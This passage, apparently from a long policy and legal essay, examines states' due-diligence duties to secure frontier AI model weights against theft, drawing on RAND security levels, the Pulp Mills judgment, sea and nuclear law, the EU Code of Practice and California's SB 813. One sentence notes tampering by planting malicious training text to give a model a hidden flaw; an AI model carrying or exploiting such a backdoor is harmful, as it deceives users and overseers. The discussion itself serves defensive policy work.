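Building "at its own risk" also makes more sense for a mill than for model weights, because a court can order a state to change a harmful mill but cannot order the return of every copy of a stolen model. Training itself creates risk, since a thief can take a capable model as soon as training has produced it.

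Uruguay also relied on Article 9 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles. That article allows a state to authorise an activity after consultations fail, but it must take the affected state's interests into account. The Commission's commentary adds that failing to take the required precautions does not in itself make the activity unlawful. The affected state can demand better precautions. Under Article 6, a state must withdraw its permission where necessary if the operator breaks the conditions attached to it.

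No international court appears to have adopted the Kalkar rule as a general principle. But the first answer may lead to a similar result in extreme cases. If a state must use all the means reasonably available to it, those means include refusing permission or granting it only for a smaller activity, which a government can do even when engineers cannot build SL5.

A government would therefore not have to require SL5 if no one can yet achieve it, but it would still have to consider other restrictions. Whether failing to impose them would be unreasonable depends on how burdensome they are and how much harm they would prevent. A complete ban on training might be justified if a theft could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. For most models, lighter restrictions would probably be enough.

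### What a developer can do below SL5

A developer can begin by using the model in fewer places. RAND distinguishes between training, research, use inside the company, public access over the internet, and copies that customers run on their own premises. A developer could, for example, refuse to supply such copies and still serve the same customers from its own data centres.

Suppose each copy of the weights has a 0.5% chance of being stolen in a year, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then about 9.5% with 20 copies and about 1.5% with three. The real benefit of having fewer copies would probably be smaller, because copies often share software and staff, and one flaw could expose them all. But three sites are easier to guard well than 20.

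Reducing the number of people with access is more controversial, and RAND's experts disagreed over whether it had to fall to the low tens. RAND suggests that the restricted interfaces it lists at SL3 can ease the conflict, because they let researchers experiment on the model without letting them copy the whole file.

Delaying a model's release gives only limited protection against theft. Fewer machines need the weights, but the file already exists and a state can still steal it. If that happens during the delay, the attacker has the model while most defenders do not. Delaying training avoids this problem because there is nothing to steal yet, though everyone waits longer for the benefits. A developer that doubts it can protect the weights of its next model should therefore consider delaying training. If the model already exists, giving selected defenders access through a guarded service may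 be better than withholding it from everyone.

A government that allows work to continue below SL5 should also have a funded plan for reaching it. RAND advises organisations that must reach several security levels within a few years to start the slowest measures immediately, alongside the easier ones. Gekker and colleagues call for public funding of security measures that companies cannot justify commercially. A court could check whether the government had set a budget and begun this work, even if it could not judge whether the finished system would stop an attack by a state.

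Without such a plan, the defence of impossibility should weaken each year. RAND warned in 2024 that some of the work could take years. If a government did nothing until 2029 and then said that SL5 was impossible, its own delay would be part of the reason. The law of state responsibility limits a related defence in the same way. A state generally cannot plead *force majeure*, an irresistible event that prevents it from performing a duty, if its own conduct caused the situation.

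### OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's pledge

When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for its model Astra, it also paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened security requirements. It began releasing the model less than four weeks later.

The pause was closer to shrinking an activity than to stopping it, because it covered only the work that fell short of the requirements. It followed the logic of the Kalkar ruling in one respect, since the affected work had to wait until the security was in place. But OpenAI wrote the requirements itself, so it was free to choose ones it could meet within weeks. The pause does not show that Astra's protection would stop a state.

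Anthropic had moved in the other direction in February, when it removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so whether it pauses now depends partly on its rivals. The old pledge, if kept, would have come close to the Kalkar rule.

OpenAI's pause was an action, whereas Anthropic changed a promise, so comparing the two doesn't fairly show that OpenAI is the more careful company. Anthropic also announced its six-week training delay after dropping the pledge.

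OpenAI's conduct is probably the more useful evidence for a court, because a developer that has already paused unsafe work on its most advanced model cannot easily argue that pausing is impracticable. Anthropic's change is evidence that a developer may abandon a promise to restrain itself when its competitors have made no similar promise. A government that wants developers to pause in these circumstances should therefore put the duty in a law or licence.

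### If one state holds back

The strongest objection to such a law is that foreign developers would not have to obey it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, estimated that America led China by six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier.

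A pause until SL5 is ready could last two years or more, several times as long as that lead. If the United States stopped and China did not, an equally dangerous model would probably appear anyway, perhaps with weaker protection. The neighbours the duty is meant to protect might then be no safer.

But poor security can also make a country lose its lead. Suppose there is a 30% chance (an invented figure) that a rival will steal the newest American model, and that the theft would erase a lead of six and a half months. The expected loss is then about two months. Even if the United States ignored the harm a theft could do to everyone else, a shorter delay that removed this danger would leave it better off in the race, but a two-year pause would not.

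80,000 Hours, a non-profit whose presenter favours slowing down if safety requires it, also disputes that China would catch up so easily. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and Chinese developers depend heavily on American chips. If that is right, the United States could slow down somewhat and also slow China by restricting chip sales. This depends on how well the restrictions work and how soon China can make enough good chips of its own.

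In the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, the court expected each state to do its share even if its efforts alone would not have been enough. By that reasoning, a government could not excuse weak security merely by pointing to another country's failure. However, efforts to prevent a massacre usually add to each other, while one country's restraint in an AI race may only change who builds the dangerous model first. A court could reasonably consider this difference when deciding whether the law required a long pause.

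The objection is much weaker against smaller measures. Deleting unnecessary copies of the weights or restricting access to them gives a rival little advantage and makes the model harder for the rival to steal. Nevo argues that developing the tools for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, because the country can decide later when to use them.

Developers want their rivals to be bound by the most expensive measures too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Google DeepMind, which recommends SL4 for a model that could automate AI research and says the whole frontier field must adopt it. Adoption across countries would require an agreement. A government that believes it cannot safely pause alone has a good reason to seek one, and proposing it is also one of the means available to that government while SL5 remains out of reach.

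## How do outside technical standards enter a state's obligations?

Governments that agreed to protect model weights would also have to agree on how secure the weights must be. They could write the security measures into a treaty or refer to a document that engineers maintain, such as RAND's security levels. A technical standard like this does not bind states on its own, but a treaty can require states to follow it, and a court can use it as evidence of how hard a state should have tried. The *Pulp Mills* judgment contains an example of each use.

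### The River Uruguay treaty

In Article 41(a) of their 1975 treaty, Argentina and Uruguay promised to prevent pollution of the river by adopting appropriate rules and measures. These had to comply with applicable international agreements and be "in keeping, where relevant, with the guidelines and recommendations of international technical bodies".

Argentina called this a "referral clause". It argued that the clause made other environmental treaties, including conventions on wetlands and persistent pollutants, part of the river treaty, so the International Court of Justice could decide whether Uruguay had broken those too. The Court disagreed. It relied on the original Spanish text, because the English translation had left out two words, and held that the clause governs how each country makes its own rules.

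The court also said that a country's rules must comply with the international agreements that apply to it. It added that guidelines are not formally binding, but that a country must take relevant ones into account so that its rules are compatible with them.

Argentina challenged Uruguay's environmental impact assessment, the study of likely damage that a country carries out before it allows a project. Argentina relied partly on the Espoo Convention, a treaty about such studies, but it did not apply because neither country had joined it. Argentina also cited non-binding goals and principles that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had adopted in 1987. The court held in paragraph 205 that both countries had to take these into account, because Article 41(a) covered guidelines from an international technical body.

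A vague guideline stays vague even when a treaty clause makes it relevant, so Argentina gained very little from the UNEP principles. They call for an assessment as detailed as the likely environmental effects warrant, and for a description of practical alternatives "as appropriate". Argentina complained that Uruguay had not considered other sites for the mill. The judges noted that the company had evaluated four and rejected one because it had little fresh water and was an important bird habitat. They dismissed the complaint and left the specific content of the assessment to each country.

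A similar clause covering RAND's lists of controls would have more effect, because those lists are far more precise than the UNEP principles. No treaty appears to contain such a clause for model weights, and the wording of Article 41(a) would probably exclude RAND's work. Neither RAND nor the SL5 Task Force, which drafted the standard for the highest security level, is an international technical body in the ordinary sense. Negotiators who wanted states to consult these documents would need broader wording, such as "relevant technical guidance".

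### "Generally accepted" rules at sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has a stronger clause. Article 211(2) requires a state's pollution laws for ships flying its flag to "at least have the same effect" as generally accepted international rules and standards. States develop those standards outside the convention, through the competent international organisation or a diplomatic conference, so they can update them without renegotiating it.

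For shipping, that organisation is usually the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency. In a written statement to ITLOS, the IMO (2023) acknowledged that there are no specific criteria for deciding when a standard has become generally accepted. It argued that participation by 175 member states and virtually every body with an interest in regulating ships supports treating its own standards as generally accepted. The IMO has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its large membership is good evidence of acceptance.

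The tribunal in the 2016 South China Sea arbitration applied a similar clause, Article 94, when it judged whether Chinese ships had manoeuvred safely. As The Diplomat's *The Important South China Sea Ruling No One Is Talking About* (2016) explains, the tribunal treated the 1972 regulations for preventing collisions as generally accepted rules that a flag state must follow. Both China and the Philippines had joined those regulations, so the case did not test whether the clause can bind a state to rules it never joined.

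The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, suggest that a treaty can bring outside technical standards into a state's obligations. On their reading, countries that have ratified the Law of the Sea Convention may have to comply with the international rules on ships' garbage even if they have not accepted them separately.

Other articles of the convention require less of states. A coastal state that sets up sea lanes in its territorial waters only has to take the IMO's recommendations into account. The accepted standards can also limit what a state may demand. A coastal state that adopts additional rules for a sensitive area off its coast may not make foreign ships meet design or equipment standards other than the generally accepted ones.

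A treaty on weights could copy that limit to stop governments from using security as an excuse to keep out foreign AI companies. But the limit would also stop a cautious government from requiring more than the international minimum, and that drawback seems to outweigh the benefit while experts still disagree about what SL4 and SL5 involve.

RAND's security levels would not qualify as generally accepted today. Google DeepMind and Anthropic refer to them in their policies, but acceptance has to come from states, and no organisation sets standards for AI security as the IMO does for ships. The SL5 draft is further from acceptance, since it is only version 0.1.

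### Nuclear material

The law on nuclear material is a closer parallel, because it too requires states to guard something dangerous against theft. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes detailed recommendations for doing this, known as INFCIRC/225. A state may have no treaty duty to follow them in every detail.

Much of the original convention on the protection of nuclear material dealt with international transport. Its parties later adopted an amendment that requires each of them to set up a domestic protection regime, with laws and a competent authority, and to apply 12 fundamental principles. Under these principles, a state should base its protection on a current evaluation of the threat, make it stricter for more dangerous material, and build it in several layers.

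The treaty does not include the IAEA's detailed recommendations, but the fifth revision of those recommendations uses the treaty's 12 principles. The recommendations are therefore an obvious place to look for what a principle means in practice. A state that departed from them would not automatically break the treaty, but it would need to explain how else it had applied the principles.

This is probably the best approach for weights. A treaty could state the principle that protection must match the attackers a model is likely to attract, and leave the specific controls to separate guidance. RAND's levels could serve as a first draft of that guidance, because they already grade protection by attacker and require layers of defence. An international body would still have to adopt them, since the parties to a treaty are unlikely to accept a private report as the official explanation of their duties.

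The nuclear amendment also shows how slowly treaties can change. According to the IAEA, work on it had been progressing since 1999. The parties adopted the text by consensus on 8 July 2005, and it entered into force almost 11 years later, on 8 May 2016 (IAEA, *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, 2021). RAND took only two years to move from calling SL5 impossible to describing how purpose-built sites could reach it. If negotiators put a list of controls in the treaty itself, the list could be out of date before the treaty took effect.

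### Evidence of what diligence requires

A court can also use a technical document that no treaty mentions. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina argued that Uruguay should have required the mill to use the best available techniques (BAT), meaning the most effective methods that are practicable in the industry. Argentina complained that the mill lacked an empty basin for catching spills and a third stage of wastewater treatment, which would have removed more phosphorus and other nutrients.

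Uruguay replied that the mill was one of the best in the world. It said a third stage was feasible but would use much more energy and more chemicals, and produce more carbon emissions and sludge, so the environment would not be better off overall.

The International Court of Justice held in paragraph 223 that due diligence includes careful consideration of the technology a plant will use. It then judged this plant's technology against a reference document on the pulp and paper industry that the European Commission had published in December 2001. Neither country belongs to the European Union, but the Court used the document because both sides had called it the industry standard.

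According to that document, about 80% of the world's pulp already came from the process the mill used. The mill also bleached its pulp without elemental chlorine and treated its wastewater in two stages. Although the mill lacked the third stage, the court found no evidence that it fell short of BAT in the amount of effluent it discharged per tonne of pulp. In support of this finding, the court noted that there was no clear evidence that the mill had exceeded the applicable discharge limits.

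The 80% figure is weak evidence of quality, because a common process is not necessarily the best one. The discharge per tonne is more informative because it measures what reaches the river. In a case about weights, the equivalent would be a test of whether a skilled team could steal them, which is much harder than sampling wastewater.

The judgment may also have been too lenient on Uruguay. Maljean-Dubois and Richard (2017), in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, criticise the court's approach to technical evidence as too cautious. They suspect that the court had decided in advance not to disturb Uruguay's largest foreign investment, and then reasoned towards that result. They can't prove this, but their criticism is a reason not to rely on the judgment for how strictly a court would apply a technical standard. It is better authority for the narrower point that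 a court may use one.

In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice gave this practice a broader basis. The Court had earlier found that a state must consider current standards when it evaluates environmental risks, and paragraph 287 applies that finding to due diligence. Those standards may come from binding or non-binding norms, including "recommended technical norms and practices, as appropriate". A standard can therefore be relevant even if one or both parties to a dispute have not accepted it, though "as appropriate" lets the court decide how much it counts.

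Decisions that states adopt at the regular conferences of the climate treaties can also help to show what customary law is, if they reflect what states do and express a belief that the law requires it. The court would have to check this for each decision. A RAND report could not provide the same evidence, because RAND does not represent any state. The report's security levels could help a court measure diligence once a duty exists, but they could not show that states owe the duty.

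Paragraph 289 divides the duty to prevent environmental harm into substantive elements, such as taking appropriate measures, and procedural ones, such as notifying and consulting other states. RAND's levels would help only with the substantive elements, because they describe how to stop a theft but not whom a government should warn after one.

### Could a court use RAND's levels now?

Suppose Norway sued another country because attackers had used a model stolen from a developer there against Norwegian hospitals. Suppose also that the court had jurisdiction and accepted that the duty to prevent significant harm applied. Norway would argue that a model this dangerous needed SL3 and that the other country's government had let the developer stop at SL2.

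The case would look much like *Pulp Mills* if the other government agreed that RAND's levels were the industry standard. But a well-advised government would object that a research organisation wrote the levels, that RAND describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that no government had adopted them.

Norway could answer that leading developers use the levels in their own policies, and that the minimum list of attackers in the European Commission's Code of Practice closely follows RAND's OC3. This is good evidence that specialists take the scale seriously, but weaker evidence of what this government had accepted, since a company's policy does not commit the state that hosts it. Norway's best evidence would be an official document from the other government, such as a licence or procurement rule that required SL3 for similar models.

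A court would probably give the levels some weight and hear experts on the rest. It would have less reason to rely on the SL5 draft, because Thiergart and colleagues expect to refine this first version significantly and say it still lacks many other controls necessary for SL5. A government could hardly breach its duty by failing to require every measure in an unfinished draft.

### What would official adoption change?

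If NIST, the American standards agency, adopted the levels, the United States could no longer easily dismiss them as a private opinion. Much of the technical work would carry over, because RAND's detailed SL3 controls and the SL5 draft both build on NIST's catalogue. But NIST is a national agency, so its approval would mainly show what the American government considers sensible.

NIST has drafted official guidance on a related subject, AI data centres, but it would be voluntary. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want NIST to go further and publish voluntary security frameworks that cover the whole life of an AI system. They are mainly concerned about tampering, such as planting malicious text in the training data to give the finished model a hidden flaw. RAND's 2024 security levels don't cover sabotage, so a law that copied them wouldn't either. Thiergart and colleagues include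 tampering among the threats to SL5 systems, and plan to show in later versions how their controls relate to those the US Defense Department requires for classified data.

A foreign court would give more weight to a standard adopted by ISO and IEC, which publish joint international standards. Their members are national standards bodies from many countries, so an ISO/IEC standard would fit the phrase "international technical bodies" in a clause like Article 41(a). It would still be voluntary until a law or treaty required it. Negotiating the text could also weaken the controls, especially at SL4 and SL5, because some of the countries voting on it have intelligence agencies that those levels are meant to keep out.

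ETSI, a European standards organisation, has a more direct connection to legislation. The European Union can ask it for a standard to support an EU law, and companies that meet the standard may then be presumed to comply with that law. Such a standard would give the levels practical force in Europe and some influence on companies elsewhere that want to sell there.

Standards could have the strongest legal effect when they come from a body created by a treaty. For example, a joint river commission of Argentina and Uruguay had issued water-quality standards since 1984. The International Court of Justice treated these standards as expressing the will of both countries and used them, together with the treaty and each country's own rules, to decide whether either country had broken the treaty.

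The commission's standards also protected Uruguay. The judges held that they could not find a violation unless Argentina showed that the mill's discharges had exceeded the limits in those standards. If the limits proved inadequate, the two countries should revise them. A treaty body that adopted a weak standard for securing model weights might therefore leave the states at risk worse off, because a government could defend itself by showing that it had met the standard.

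### Objections to borrowing a standard

Governments outside the United States have reason to distrust an American standard. The SL5 draft relies on American rules for buildings that hold secret intelligence, on specifications from the National Security Agency (NSA), and on advisers including the NSA's former cybersecurity director. A foreign government might see the NSA as one of the agencies it needs to keep out.

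Whether a measure works doesn't depend on where it came from. Argentina and Uruguay used a European document to argue about a South American mill, and a government can test an encryption device no matter who recommended it. The objection to a standard's foreign origin is much stronger for updates. If a treaty required compliance with an American specification and its future amendments, an American agency could change other countries' obligations without asking them. An international body should therefore control any text that a treaty makes binding, even if Americans wrote the first version.

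Industry influence is a related worry. Frontier developers, chip providers and data-centre operators all took part in the SL5 Task Force, and Thiergart and colleagues say they tried to be sensitive to competitive pressures. Industry influence could make the rules looser or stricter, since developers may want rules that cost less to follow, while their suppliers may want rules that require new products.

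Companies should help set the standards, because few other people know how a frontier model runs from day to day. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) lets outside organisations take part, while its member states adopt the rules. Governments could similarly decide which attackers a model must withstand, which is a judgement about acceptable risk, while companies advise on which controls could stop those attackers.

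A state may also be bound by a text it did not help negotiate. When the International Maritime Organization (IMO) filed its statement in 2023, ten parties to the Law of the Sea Convention, including Mali and Laos, were not IMO members. They may still have to give effect to standards that the IMO's members wrote.

Consent to a procedure in 1982 is weaker than consent to a particular rule decades later, so the usual reply, that states agreed to this when they joined the convention, is only partly convincing. A right to object to new standards would help. So would less strict wording, as in Article 41(a), which requires a state to take guidance into account but leaves it some choice about how.

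A reference can also tie states to an outdated version of a standard. If a treaty named "RAND's SL4 list of 2024", states would still be applying that list years later, whatever attackers had learned in the meantime. Even without such a treaty, courts may rely on old documents. The Commission's pulp guide was almost six years old when the mill opened and more than eight when the judges used it. A guide that old may be acceptable for paper-making, but a list of defences against hackers would be badly out of date after eight years.

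McIntyre (2011), in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, argues that the obligations in clauses like Article 41(a) can change over time. He compares the article with a 1977 treaty on a dam project on the Danube, which required Hungary and Czechoslovakia to agree on measures to protect water quality and nature. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that such provisions left the treaty open to new norms of environmental law. In *Pulp Mills*, the court similarly read a duty to carry out impact assessments into the 1975 treaty because states had since widely accepted the practice.

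This works when a treaty uses general words such as "appropriate measures", but probably not when it names a particular edition of a standard. A reference that updates automatically makes the problem of consent worse, because states agree to a text that does not exist yet. The best compromise is probably for the parties to set the required outcome through the slow process of ratification, while a technical committee updates the security controls more quickly.

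### A sample clause

A treaty clause along these lines might read:

> 1. Each Party shall exercise due diligence to ensure that developers under its jurisdiction or control protect the weights of every covered model well enough to stop most theft attempts by the attackers that Annex A assigns to that model.
>
> 2. The controls that a Party requires shall be consistent with the current edition of the Technical Guidance. A Party may accept different controls if it can show that they protect the weights at least as well.
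>
> 3. A committee of the Parties shall review the Guidance every year, and at once if a new form of attack defeats a listed control. It shall adopt changes by a two-thirds majority. A change takes effect after 90 days, or on a later date that the committee sets for controls that take longer to install.
>
> 4. A Party may object to a change within 60 days by giving written reasons. The change then does not apply to that Party, but its duty under paragraph 1 is unchanged.
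>
> 5. An amendment to Annex A binds only the Parties that ratify it.

Annex A would describe attackers as RAND does, by their number, skill, time and money. It might name the insiders and criminal gangs in RAND's OC3 category for one group of models, and the state operations in OC4 for a model like GPT-6 Astra. The descriptions should also include the best AI tools these attackers could realistically obtain. Otherwise, as real thieves became more capable, security that met the requirement would be less likely to stop them.

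The words "due diligence" and "most attempts" in paragraph 1 keep this an obligation of conduct, so a single theft would not prove a breach. The phrase "in keeping with" comes from Article 41(a), so a court would have some authority for reading it as the judges did in *Pulp Mills*, where a country's rules had to be compatible with the guidelines but did not have to copy them.

Suppose the committee's guidance recommends a chip that keeps weights encrypted while a model runs, and in 2029 researchers find a way to extract the weights from it. The committee immediately removes the chip from the guidance and recommends a temporary limit on outgoing data, which takes effect in 90 days. It allows two years for replacing the hardware. One government objects because its developers have already isolated the machines that use the chip from every outside network. Under paragraph 4 it can keep that arrangement,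 but it still has to stop the attackers in Annex A, and it now knows that the chip alone will not stop them.

One weakness of the clause is that some governments on the committee may also be trying to steal weights, and they would learn which defences the others consider inadequate. The committee could reduce this problem by publishing general controls and not discussing the details of particular sites. The two-thirds rule would stop a single hostile member from blocking every improvement, but a large enough group still could.

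A government could also object to every new edition and keep its old rules. Its written reasons would then be important evidence. Under the reasoning in the climate opinion, a court could still consider the guidance when deciding what diligence required, and ask whether the government's reasons for rejecting it were sound.

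## Does meeting a code or standard prove due care?

A developer that follows every control in a published standard can still have its weights stolen, and it will then want a court to count its compliance in its favour. How much compliance counts depends on which of four main effects the law gives it.

The weakest rule treats compliance as some *evidence* of care, which the court weighs with all the other evidence. Under a *rebuttable presumption*, the court assumes that a compliant developer was careful unless the injured party proves otherwise. An *affirmative defence* defeats the claim if the developer proves that it met the standard, even if a careful company would have done more. *Immunity* is the strongest because it ends the claim without any inquiry into how careful the developer was. Legislators use "safe harbour" for rules of very different strength, so the name alone does not show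 how much protection a developer gets.

### Driving at the speed limit in fog

Under American negligence law, complying with a safety regulation does not by itself prove due care. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, treats compliance with a statute as evidence of care, but a court may still find that the defendant should have done more. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be negligent, because the limit suits ordinary conditions and a careful driver would slow down.

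Following a regulation probably deserves more weight than following industry custom, since a regulator is supposed to think about the people at risk. But this depends on whether the regulator considered the danger that caused the harm. If the regulator had only criminals in mind, following the rule proves little about a developer's defences against a foreign intelligence agency.

Voluntary standards can also come up in a lawsuit, and they may count against the developer. The companion guide to NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks suggests that organisations plan how to halt development of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues argue that many frontier developers seem to have no such plan and so appear to be breaching a duty of care already. That goes too far. NIST lets each organisation apply the framework to suit its needs, so leaving out one suggested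 action is at most some evidence of carelessness.

Barrett and colleagues offer their voluntary standard to regulators as a way to check whether developers follow best practice. They describe its high-priority steps as minimum expectations, so a developer that took only those steps could hardly cite them as proof that it had done enough.

### The presumption that California dropped

California considered giving developers much more than this. An early version of its bill SB 813 would have let private organisations, approved by the state's Attorney General, certify AI models. Under that version, as recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if someone sued a developer over personal injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer used reasonable care, as long as the model was certified at the time of the injury.

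The legislature removed that presumption before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit against a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. An audited developer therefore gets some evidence in its favour but no further protection.

The enacted wording also refers to whether an audit took place, not whether the developer passed it. An injured hospital could presumably rely on the same provision to show that the developer ignored a weakness an auditor had found.

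SB 813 does not require developers to hire an auditor, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make them liable. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote it. But the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for auditors, so the provision may have very little effect in its first year.

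### Harmonised standards and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act does contain a presumption of compliance, but it attaches to *harmonised standards*, which ETSI and other European bodies write at the EU's request. Under Articles 40 and 55, the authorities presume that a developer who meets one complies with the duties that the standard covers. If a standard dealt only with encryption, meeting it would create no presumption that the developer adequately controls who enters the data centre.

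No harmonised standard on securing the weights of general-purpose models appears to exist yet. Until one does, developers can rely on the Code of Practice or use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Since then the Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls.

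The Code has a weaker effect than a harmonised standard. The European Commission (2025) tells developers that they can rely on its safety and security chapter to comply with the Act. But according to the chapter's first objective, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission's AI Office could therefore find a developer's security inadequate even if it accepts that the developer followed the Code. Signing is still worthwhile because a signatory knows in advance what the office will look for, while other developers have to justify a method of their own.

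Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's Code presumes that a developer has divided up responsibility for risk properly if it takes the steps on a specific list, such as giving oversight to a board committee. The commitment on weight security contains no similar presumption, which suggests that the drafters chose not to include one.

Neither the Code nor a harmonised standard would decide a lawsuit, because both concern compliance with the AI Act. Someone harmed by stolen weights would normally sue under national law, and the court could treat the Code or a standard as evidence. CSET suggests that the Code, as a minimum standard of practice, may also shape expectations outside Europe. If so, falling below the Code would probably hurt a developer more than barely meeting it would help.

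According to Kierans and colleagues, the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume that a company had breached its duty of care if it refused. The EU abandoned the proposal in 2025. A similar rule for model weights would give victims a way to obtain the developer's records.

### Does the Code name a RAND level?

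The European Commission's final Code mentions RAND's 2024 report but does not require any of its security levels. Under Measure 7.3, a developer must explain to the AI Office how its security meets its goal, including how far its measures align with international standards or "other relevant guidance", and RAND's report is the only example given. The levels, SL1 to SL5, do not appear in that measure, in the commitment on security or in the appendix that lists the controls.

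The Code's third draft probably included RAND's SL3 security goals, which the drafters appear to have removed from the final version. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has written a sample safety policy for an imaginary developer. One version called for security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals", and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) indicates that this version followed the Code's third draft. In the version that METR (2025) prepared after the final Code, the developer instead promises protection against certain attackers.

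This matters less for the outcome than for the controls. The Code's minimum list of attackers still resembles the one behind SL3, but a developer can choose its own way of stopping them. The appendix to the European Commission's Code sets out what it expects by default. For unreleased weights, a developer should:

- keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights, with an alert if someone copies them to a device it does not manage
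- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a dedicated chip
- decrypt them only for legitimate use, into memory that does not keep its contents
- admit only the staff it needs to its data centres, and inspect the sites for unauthorised people and devices
- check at least every six months which people and programs may reach the weights
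- run background checks on anyone who might gain access to them.

These duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The developer may introduce the measures in stages as the model becomes more capable.

The Code is weaker on checking whether security measures work. It calls for frequent attempts to break in, periodic tests of staff integrity and a team that responds to alarms, but it calls for independent outside reviews only where the developer's own expertise is inadequate. A developer that trusts its own security team could apparently follow the Code without letting an outsider check the measures, which is a good reason not to treat compliance as proof of due care.

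### Ohio, Texas and a heart catheter

Since 2018, Ohio's Data Protection Act has given businesses an affirmative defence to tort claims over breaches of personal information. The business must show that it had a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to one of the frameworks named in the statute. A business that shows this can defeat the claim even if a jury might have thought its security too weak.

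Texas followed in 2025, but its law gives businesses much less protection. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) only prevents victims from recovering exemplary damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. A negligent business must still pay for the harm it caused. The law covers businesses with fewer than 250 employees and sets requirements by size. A firm with fewer than 20 employees needs little more than password policies and staff training, while one with 100 or more must follow a recognised framework.

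Neither law would help a frontier developer whose weights were stolen, since both concern personal information and the Texas law excludes large firms. A legislature that adapted them to cover weights would also have to change how they refer to standards. Texas accepts conformity with NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue from which RAND built its detailed SL3 controls. But each organisation chooses its own controls from that catalogue, so two developers could both conform and have very different protection. A law on weights would need to specify the required controls or the attackers they must withstand.

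Full immunity is rarer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst inside a patient's artery. The US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims over the safety of a medical device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. Patients can still sue over a breach of the agency's own requirements.

That immunity is easier to defend for a catheter than it would be for weight security. The agency examines a particular design, and the manufacturer generally needs permission to change it in ways that affect safety. A developer's security changes whenever the developer hires an engineer or installs new software, so a review would soon be partly out of date.

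### A sponsoring state's exemption

States have a similar protection in deep-sea mining. Under Annex III, article 4(4), of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a sponsoring state is not liable for its contractor's failures if the state's laws and measures were reasonably appropriate. In paragraph 119 of the 2011 opinion, ITLOS's Chamber said this exemption is the main purpose of the rule and a related one. It then used the same wording to work out what due diligence requires.

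The exemption is closer to an affirmative defence than to immunity, because a tribunal can still examine whether the measures were appropriate. A state does not qualify for the exemption just by copying a published standard. If a government required SL3 for a model that foreign intelligence agencies were known to want, its law might match RAND's list exactly and still not be reasonably appropriate, because RAND did not design SL3 to stop those agencies.

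The Chamber also limited the exemption to the contractor's failures. A sponsoring state has direct obligations, such as applying the precautionary approach and ensuring that victims of pollution can obtain compensation, and good mining laws do not excuse it from meeting them.

### What a safe harbour encourages

The best argument for a safe harbour is that it gives developers a financial reason to improve security. In the earlier invented example about choosing a security level, moving from SL2 to SL3 costs an extra $250 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 4%. Suppose the developer would owe $4 billion in damages after any theft. Moving to SL3 would then reduce its expected damages by $240 million a year, slightly less than the move costs, so the developer stays at SL2. If an SL3 certificate brought immunity, the move would save the full $400 million a year in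 damages that the developer expects at SL2, giving it good reason to move.

However, immunity discourages developers from going beyond SL3. Suppose another $10 million a year would lower the chance of theft from 4% to 3.5%. A developer without immunity would save $20 million a year in expected damages, so it should buy the protection. If it had immunity, it would save nothing and would probably never exceed the certified level.

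Certainty also has some value, because a developer that knows which measures a court will accept can plan its spending and may find insurance more easily. Kierans and colleagues report research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and improve its access to insurance. Good records help a developer even when compliance is only evidence of due care and does not give immunity.

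The same paper warns about checklists. Researchers who studied Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster found that formal compliance had allowed people to overlook uncomfortable facts about safety. Something similar could happen with model weights. If a developer loses its protection by failing an item on a list, its staff will spend their time on the list, including items that no longer matter, and may pay less attention to new and unusual weaknesses.

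Lists also go out of date. When a framework changes, the Texas Business and Commerce Code gives a business at least a year from publication to comply with the new version. That is reasonable for a small shop's customer records but much too long for frontier weights, since one new model can be enough to make a protection outdated. International law may allow less reliance on old rules. After newer mining regulations required "best environmental practices", ITLOS's Chamber suggested reading an older set, which required only the best available technology, in light of the newer one.

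A safe harbour also depends on honest audits, but the developer usually pays the auditor. California's SB 813 deals with part of this problem. According to GovBuddy's copy of the text, a designated auditor may charge market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result. The state must also have procedures for suspending auditors with conflicts of interest or lapses in their own cybersecurity. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

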